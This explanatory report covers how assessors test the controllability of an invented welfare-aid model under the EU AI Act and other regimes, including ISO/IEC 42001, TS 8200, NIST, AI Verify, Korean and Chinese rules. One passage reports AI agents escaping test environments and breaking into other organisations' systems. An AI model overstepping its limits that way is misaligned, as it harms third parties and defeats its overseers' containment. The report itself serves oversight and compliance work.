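Because a cited standard largely settles how companies will comply, it matters who writes it. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked for more openness in standard-setting. A European Ombudsman document describes a complaint about the standards organisations and the range of experts on their AI committee. The complainant asked the Commission for documents showing the experts' affiliations, and sent it a legal paper arguing that standard-setting must respect the EU's principles of transparency and participation. The public enquiry partly addresses this concern because, as ETUC explains,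 anyone with an interest in a member country can comment without belonging to a standards body. But by that stage others have already made the main choices in the text, and welfare applicants are unlikely to know that the enquiry exists.

### Evidence for the aid system

An assessor could examine the aid system as follows (all details are invented). The rows on Articles 9 to 17 and Annex IV concern the provider, and those on Article 26 concern the city as deployer.

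| Requirement | Document or test | What an assessor would probe | What would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9: testing against limits set in advance | Dated limits and signed trial reports | Whether the limits are older than the results, and how many trials took place | A limit relaxed after a failed trial |
| Article 10: suitable data | Label audit by the benefits lawyer | Error rates for small groups | 3% wrong labels overall, but 30% for irregular earnings |
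| Article 14(4)(a): understanding and monitoring | Instructions for use and daily refusal count | Whether reviewers can name the cases the model most often gets wrong | Reviewers who know only the overall accuracy |
| Article 14(4)(b): automation bias | Results of planted errors | Catch rates, and decisions on the same files without the model | Only an attendance list from a training course |
| Article 14(4)(c): interpretation | Test with sample screens | What reviewers conclude from a score of 0.1 | Reviewers who read it as low confidence in a refusal |
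| Article 14(4)(d): override | Test that follows a decision to the payment | Recent overrides, chosen by the assessor | A nightly program that restores refusals |
| Article 14(4)(e): stop | 299 timed stops and an unannounced drill | Whether every application is still there and reviewers can continue by hand | 159 applications left out of 160 |
| Article 15: accuracy and feedback loops | Declared accuracy and update plan | Where the labels for retraining come from | Accepted proposals reused as correct answers without a check |
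| Article 17: quality management | Accountability framework and release rule | Who can refuse release, and whether anyone ever has | A sales manager who can overrule the refusal |
| Annex IV: documentation | Version history | Whether the tested version is the one in use | Test reports for version 3 while version 4 is running |
| Article 26: competent overseers | Training records, staffing plan and interviews | Time per file, and how managers treat reviewers who often overrule the model | Each override counted against the reviewer |
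| Article 26: suspension and logs | Withdrawal drill and log archive | Who can suspend the model on a Friday evening, and whether staff can reconstruct an old decision | Logs deleted while appeals are pending |
| Article 26: informing applicants | Application forms and decision letters | Whether a refused applicant would know about the model | No mention of the model |

The assessor should choose the cases, because a provider can always find a few overrides that worked. Even then, a small sample proves little. If an assessor traces 20 random overrides to the payment file and all are correct, the zero-failure rule shows only that the failure rate is below about 14 per cent. Comparing all overrides with payments, as described earlier, gives much stronger evidence.

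The trial in which the city's reviewers wrongly overruled 5 per cent of correct grants shows why assessors have to apply the articles together. The reviewers might have had all five abilities listed in Article 14(4), yet their review raised the daily harm from 72 to 76.4 units. An assessor could reasonably conclude that this was not effective oversight. The provider might reply that Article 14 requires only that people *can* oversee the system, and that the city gave them too little time. The assessor can avoid this argument by checking the limits fixed under Article 9. The trial failed to meet one of them, so the provider should not sign the declaration until a new trial meets them all.

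### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. These rules concern the model itself, while the high-risk rules concern a system with a particular purpose. If the city's supplier built the aid system on a large language model, the model's developer would have to follow the general-purpose rules and the supplier the high-risk rules. The developer's compliance would not show that the city's reviewers could overrule a refusal.

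The obligations for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* sets out, but the article on fines took effect later. All providers must document their models. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act says pose "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

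The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these obligations. Its safety and security chapter lists loss of control as one of the risks that signatories must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary. To demonstrate compliance, providers can rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate, but the amending regulation confirms that codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity. A signatory therefore has less legal protection than a company that follows a harmonised standard.

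The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The July amendment also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can inspect premises, order companies to give access to their systems, and make their promises of improvement legally binding. National authorities still supervise most organisations that only use such a system, including the city.

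The first major test of these powers may concern what companies do before release. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, the Commission reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) notes that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

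The text offers some support to each side. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains two exemptions in Article 2. Paragraph 6 exempts models that developers create and put into service solely for scientific research, so it is unlikely to cover a model that a company intends to sell. Paragraph 8, which is more promising for the companies, exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. This seems to cover testing an unreleased model in a sandbox.

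But the exemption in paragraph 8 does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that attacks a real company's servers has acted in the real world. The companies can answer that the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and that their staff believed they were running a simulation. On that reading, a test would stay exempt if its containment failed by accident, so companies would have less reason to check the containment.

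Two other arguments against the exemption do not depend on what the testers believed. First, the exemption ends once the company releases the model, so it does not cover tests of a model already on sale. A system can also enter service without a public release if its provider uses it in the EU for its intended purpose, such as when European staff work with a new coding agent. Second, Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to address risks from a model's development as well as its use. The companies could reply that this duty begins only when the model reaches the market.

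If the exemption applies, the Commission may have little power under the Act over a dangerous test until the model is released, and none if the developer never releases it. Paragraph 8 would still not excuse breaking into computers, because exempt activities must comply with other EU law, and unauthorised access can be a crime whether or not the AI Act applies.

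## Assessing controllability against international standards and other countries' rules

The AI Act does not cover a system that a city outside the EU buys and uses locally, so the city has to judge its supplier on other evidence. Suppliers offer plenty, including certificates, completed checklists and references to ISO standards. An assessor should first find out whether each document is based on an examination of the supplier's organisation, its development process, the system itself or the people who oversee it. A good result for one of these is only weak evidence about the others.

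### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to manage its work with AI. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), the European edition, applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services involving AI. CEN's adoption of the standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

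Certification bodies check whether an organisation meets the standard. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) explains that a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for these bodies so that their auditors are competent to assess organisations working with AI. A certificate normally lasts three years, with at least one audit a year.

The word "control" causes confusion because its meaning varies between standards. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, but in a management standard a control is any measure for managing risk, such as a written policy. ISO/IEC TS 8200 similarly notes that ISO/IEC guidance on AI risk management uses "control" for an organisation's ability to influence or restrict risky activities. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise that it has implemented all 38 controls even if its product has no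 working stop switch.

A supplier may leave out some of the 38 controls if it explains why in its statement of applicability. An assessor should read that statement and check the certificate's scope, because the certificate may cover a different product or only part of the company.

### How a certified supplier can fail a stop test

In an invented example, a second city with no release rule of its own buys the aid system because the supplier holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In March, one of the city's testers suspends the model and finds only 159 of the day's 160 applications. The supplier logs the fault, assesses the risk, assigns an engineer and schedules the repair for September.

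In June, an auditor from the certification body picks this fault from the log. The supplier has recorded and assessed it and assigned someone to repair it, so the auditor confirms the certificate. A strict auditor might object to the September date, but could complete the audit without pressing the switch. If the city suspends the model ten times before the repair, and each stop loses one application, ten families will never get an answer.

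The auditor examined whether the supplier handles faults in an orderly way, and it does, so nobody has been dishonest. Timing adds to the problem, because a supplier that releases a new version every month will release about eleven between annual audits. A tester could try the stop on each version in minutes.

Conversely, a two-person company with no certificate might build a stop function that passes all 299 tests. The tests would show the city that this version stops reliably, but the city would have less reason to trust the next one, since nobody has checked how the company manages changes. A certificate is therefore most useful as evidence about the supplier's future behaviour.

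### Specifying and testing the system

Of these documents, TS 8200 comes closest to establishing whether people can control a given system. ISO/IEC published it in April 2024 as a technical specification, a type of document used when a subject is still developing or ISO's members are not yet ready to agree on a full international standard. ISO normally reviews technical specifications after three years, so its review would fall in 2027. ISO/IEC describes TS 8200 as "primarily intended as a guidance" for design and use, and it is not binding unless a contract or a regulator makes it so.

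Besides its requirements, TS 8200 has a clause on controllability levels. A graded scale suits the subject, since ISO/IEC describes external control as a spectrum from none to direct control. A buyer could use levels to compare products or to set a minimum in a tender. But any single grade can hide the failure of one control. The aid model reports its state and stops when told to, so it might get a respectable grade despite losing an application. An assessor who receives a grade should ask for the tests behind it.

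Annexes A and B provide sample documentation for verification and validation results. Both are informative, meaning they illustrate a possible format and contain no requirements. A shared format makes it easier to compare two suppliers and spot untested controls. ISO/IEC also defines a test completion report, which summarises the testing. The assessor should see the individual records too, because a summary of 299 successes in 300 stops may not show that the failure occurred with a full queue.

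None of this certifies the system. Certification would need a conformity assessment scheme, with rules on who tests, against which requirements and how often. ISO's list of AI projects in June 2026 included draft guidance on developing such schemes for AI systems (ISO/IEC 42007), but someone would still have to write a scheme for controllability. A draft on verification and validation, ISO/IEC 42119-3, is further along. According to ISO (2026), national standards bodies had until 24 September 2026 to vote on it.

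### Guidance on human oversight

ISO/IEC is preparing a separate document on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes it as guidance on human control and monitoring that extends TS 8200 and applies throughout a system's life. National bodies voted on the draft for twelve weeks, until 16 February 2026. By June, ISO had registered it as a final draft, the stage before publication, but it was not among the final drafts ISO sent out for a vote in July. A supplier that claims to follow ISO/IEC 42105 should therefore specify which version it means.

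Guidance of this kind can help an organisation set up oversight, but it cannot establish whether four particular reviewers catch errors. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed that gap in September 2026, arguing that a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

Crick (2026) adds in *Human rights in the loop* that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act within the time available. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, proposes three tests: controllability, authority and contestability.

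The city's stops and overrides, and the way managers treat reviewers who disagree with the model, already provide evidence for the first two tests. Contestability, the ability of applicants to challenge a decision, needs separate evidence. An assessor could choose 20 refused applicants who appealed and measure how long each appeal took to reach someone who could change the decision.

### NIST's framework

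The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and divides the work into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Some of the detailed outcomes under these functions concern oversight:

| NIST outcome | What the organisation should have | What it could show for the aid system |
|---|---|---|
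| Govern 3.2 | Defined roles and responsibilities for people who work with AI and oversee it | A list of who may override, suspend and restart the model |
| Map 3.5 | Oversight processes that it has defined, assessed and documented | The review procedure and the results of planted errors |
| Manage 2.4 | Mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for superseding, disengaging or deactivating a system that departs from its intended use | The record of the stop tests |

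Manage 2.4 is the NIST outcome closest to controllability. But NIST sets no time limit for deactivation and no acceptable failure rate, so each organisation chooses its own. NIST does not certify organisations, so a supplier that claims to be "aligned with NIST" is describing itself. An assessor can check the claim only by asking what the supplier did for each outcome.

American federal agencies are also bound by memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires human oversight, intervention and accountability for "high-impact" uses of AI, including decisions on eligibility for government benefits. Agencies had a year to comply. They must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the memorandum's minimum practices, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. A federal agency running something like the aid model would have to follow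 the memorandum, but a city would not.

### Singapore's AI Verify

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework with accompanying software, in 2022. The software tests properties such as fairness and robustness. For human agency and oversight, the organisation completes a list of process checks and supplies documents as evidence. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from Individual Elements of the AI Verify Process* matches these checks to NIST's categories.

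Check 10.4.1, for example, requires the organisation to have a mechanism to review a model's performance after release, continuously or at regular intervals. The organisation could review the model every two years, or after an event such as the arrival of new data, a change in circumstances or a substantial modification. The city might submit its written schedule, the list of changes that reopen the release decision, and the report of its latest review.

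That is useful evidence, but a system could pass the check even if its reviews were too far apart. If the city reviewed the model only every two years, the model would make proposals on 80,000 applications between reviews. At an error rate of 5 per cent, 4,000 of those proposals would be wrong. An assessor should therefore judge whether the interval suits the system, as well as whether a schedule exists.

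Under another check, on safety, the organisation should document its reasons for decisions about risk to show regulators and auditors that people have taken "sufficient responsibility". These records would help an investigator find out who approved the aid model, but they would not show that anyone could stop it.

AI Verify covers development in more detail than its heading on oversight suggests, and several of its checks directly support human control of training. Organisations should have separate permissions for starting a training job, reviewing a model and deploying it. They should also record the distribution of inputs and results, so that they notice if a retrained model diverges, and be able to reproduce the training process. The checks on data include having a representative group of people assign the labels. This may reduce some biases, but a diverse group would still have repeated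 the city's mistake with irregular earnings if everyone had followed the office's rule.

The crosswalk is also an imperfect shortcut from one framework to the other. It matches only one oversight check to the category containing NIST's outcome on deactivation, and that check covers control measures for self-learning or autonomous systems only in general terms. A written plan could satisfy it before anyone has tested the switch. The crosswalk adds a safety check on fault tolerance, which a supplier might plan to meet with a parallel system, either AI-based or conventional. If the city offered its manual process as the conventional system, the assessor should ask where the three additional reviewers would come from.

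### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore has since published guidance for systems that act with less supervision. It launched the framework on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA wrote the framework for organisations that deploy agents, and recommends both technical and non-technical measures.

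FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* reports that, under the framework, organisations should first limit the risk by choosing suitable tasks and restricting an agent's autonomy and access to tools and data. They should then make people meaningfully accountable by defining significant checkpoints that require human approval. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists factors for assessing the risk, including how much error the field can tolerate, how complex the task is, and whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions.

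This fits the rule proposed earlier that people approve an agent's few irreversible actions. The weakness is that the organisation decides which checkpoints are "significant". An assessor can check the agent's log to confirm that a person approved every irreversible action. The assessor should also try to get an unapproved message past the checkpoint, because a policy document may not show whether the checkpoint is a block on the mail server or only a line in the agent's prompt.

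### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act is binding, unlike Singapore's framework, which was launched on the day the Act took effect. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024. It places special duties on operators of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for medical care, hiring, loans and public bodies' decisions on eligibility for services.

Under Article 34, these operators must ensure that people manage and supervise the system. They must also plan how to manage risks, explain results and protect users, and keep documents on the measures they took. Under another article, developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and prepare for safety incidents.

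These duties apply to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, so they would bind the supplier of the aid model more clearly than a city that only uses it. Article 34 is much less specific than Article 14 of the EU's Act, since it does not list what the supervisors must be able to do. A supplier could appoint a supervisor and still deliver a model that loses applications when it stops.

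Enforcement is mild. The science ministry can investigate an operator and order it to correct or suspend a violation, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A supplier that neglects human supervision can be fined only if it disobeys a subsequent order. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. For a large company, the possible suspension of a service is probably a stronger incentive than the fine.

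The Act encourages operators to have high-impact AI certified before they offer it, and public bodies must give priority to certified products when considering what to use. This could reward careful suppliers, but it also makes it more important that a certificate covers the system and not just the company. Otherwise, a Korean city might favour a supplier whose product would fail the stop test.

### What "controllable" means in China

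Several Chinese rules require roughly the kind of human control described so far. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, people can refuse a decision that an organisation made solely by automated means if it has a major effect on their rights. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require providers to have mechanisms for manual intervention.

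China's trial measures for ethics review apply much earlier in a system's life. Since December 2023, organisations whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas have had to set up a committee to review projects before they begin. Outside experts must also review certain projects, including highly autonomous systems that make decisions in situations that pose risks to safety or health. An insulin pump that sets its own doses might need this outside review, but the aid model probably does not, because people make the decisions.

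*Kekong*, the Chinese word for "controllable", has more than one meaning in politics and industry. The national ethical norms of 2021 use it for human control and include people's right to stop an AI system at any time. In the phrase *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable", it refers to technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off. President Xi Jinping used both senses at a Politburo session in April 2025, when he called for independent and controllable AI hardware and software and for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable.

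State control is another aim. The rule on manual intervention in recommendation algorithms covers prominent places such as home pages and lists of popular searches, where providers must promote content that reflects "mainstream" values. An editor who moves an approved story to the top of the page is using a control point as ISO/IEC defines it. The ethics measures also require expert review of systems that can mobilise public opinion, which they list alongside highly autonomous systems.

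China's concern about human control appears to be more than a pretext, since the 2025 version of its AI Safety Governance Framework made preventing loss of control one of its principles. European governments share its worry about suppliers and pursue a similar aim under the name of digital sovereignty. This worry also bears on controllability, because a foreign company that can switch off the aid model remotely could do so against the city's wishes.

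An assessor who reads that a Chinese system is "controllable" therefore has to find out who controls what. The word may mean that the system runs on Chinese chips, that the authorities can influence its content, or that an operator can stop it, and only the last is evidence about whether the system passes the stop test.

### Comparing the instruments

The table sorts the instruments by what they examine. "Binding" means legally binding, although a contract can make any of the voluntary instruments compulsory for a supplier.

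| Instrument | Binding? | What it examines | Stages covered | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Organisation | All, through the organisation's procedures | Certification body |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | No | System | All, with most detail on design and testing | Supplier, or a tester whom the customer chooses |
| ISO/IEC 42105 (final draft in June 2026) | No | Human oversight, as a process | All | Organisation itself |
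| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | Organisation and process | All | Organisation itself |
| AI Verify | No | Process, with technical tests of some system properties | Data, training, release and use | Organisation itself, or a tester it hires |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents | No | Process and limits on the agent | Mainly planning, release and use | Organisation itself |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, for federal agencies | Process for each high-impact use | Testing before release, and use | The agency |
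| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | Operator's measures | Mainly supply and use; all stages for the largest models | Operator, with investigations by the ministry |
| China's rules on recommendation algorithms | Yes | Provider's processes and the running service | Mainly use | Provider, with inspections by the authorities |
| China's ethics review measures | Yes | Research project | Before and during development | Ethics committee, plus outside experts for listed projects |

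No row in the table focuses mainly on the individual overseer. Several instruments require training or clear responsibilities, but the binding rules in the table set no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch and no time limit for stopping a system. The system's buyer or user has to set those numbers.

The second city could most easily set them in the purchase contract. The contract could require the supplier to repeat the stop test on every new version, under the five conditions described earlier and with one of the city's testers present, and to keep the results in the format of TS 8200's sample records. The city would accept a version only if all 160 applications were still there after the test. With that clause, the supplier would have delayed its own payment by leaving the repair until September.
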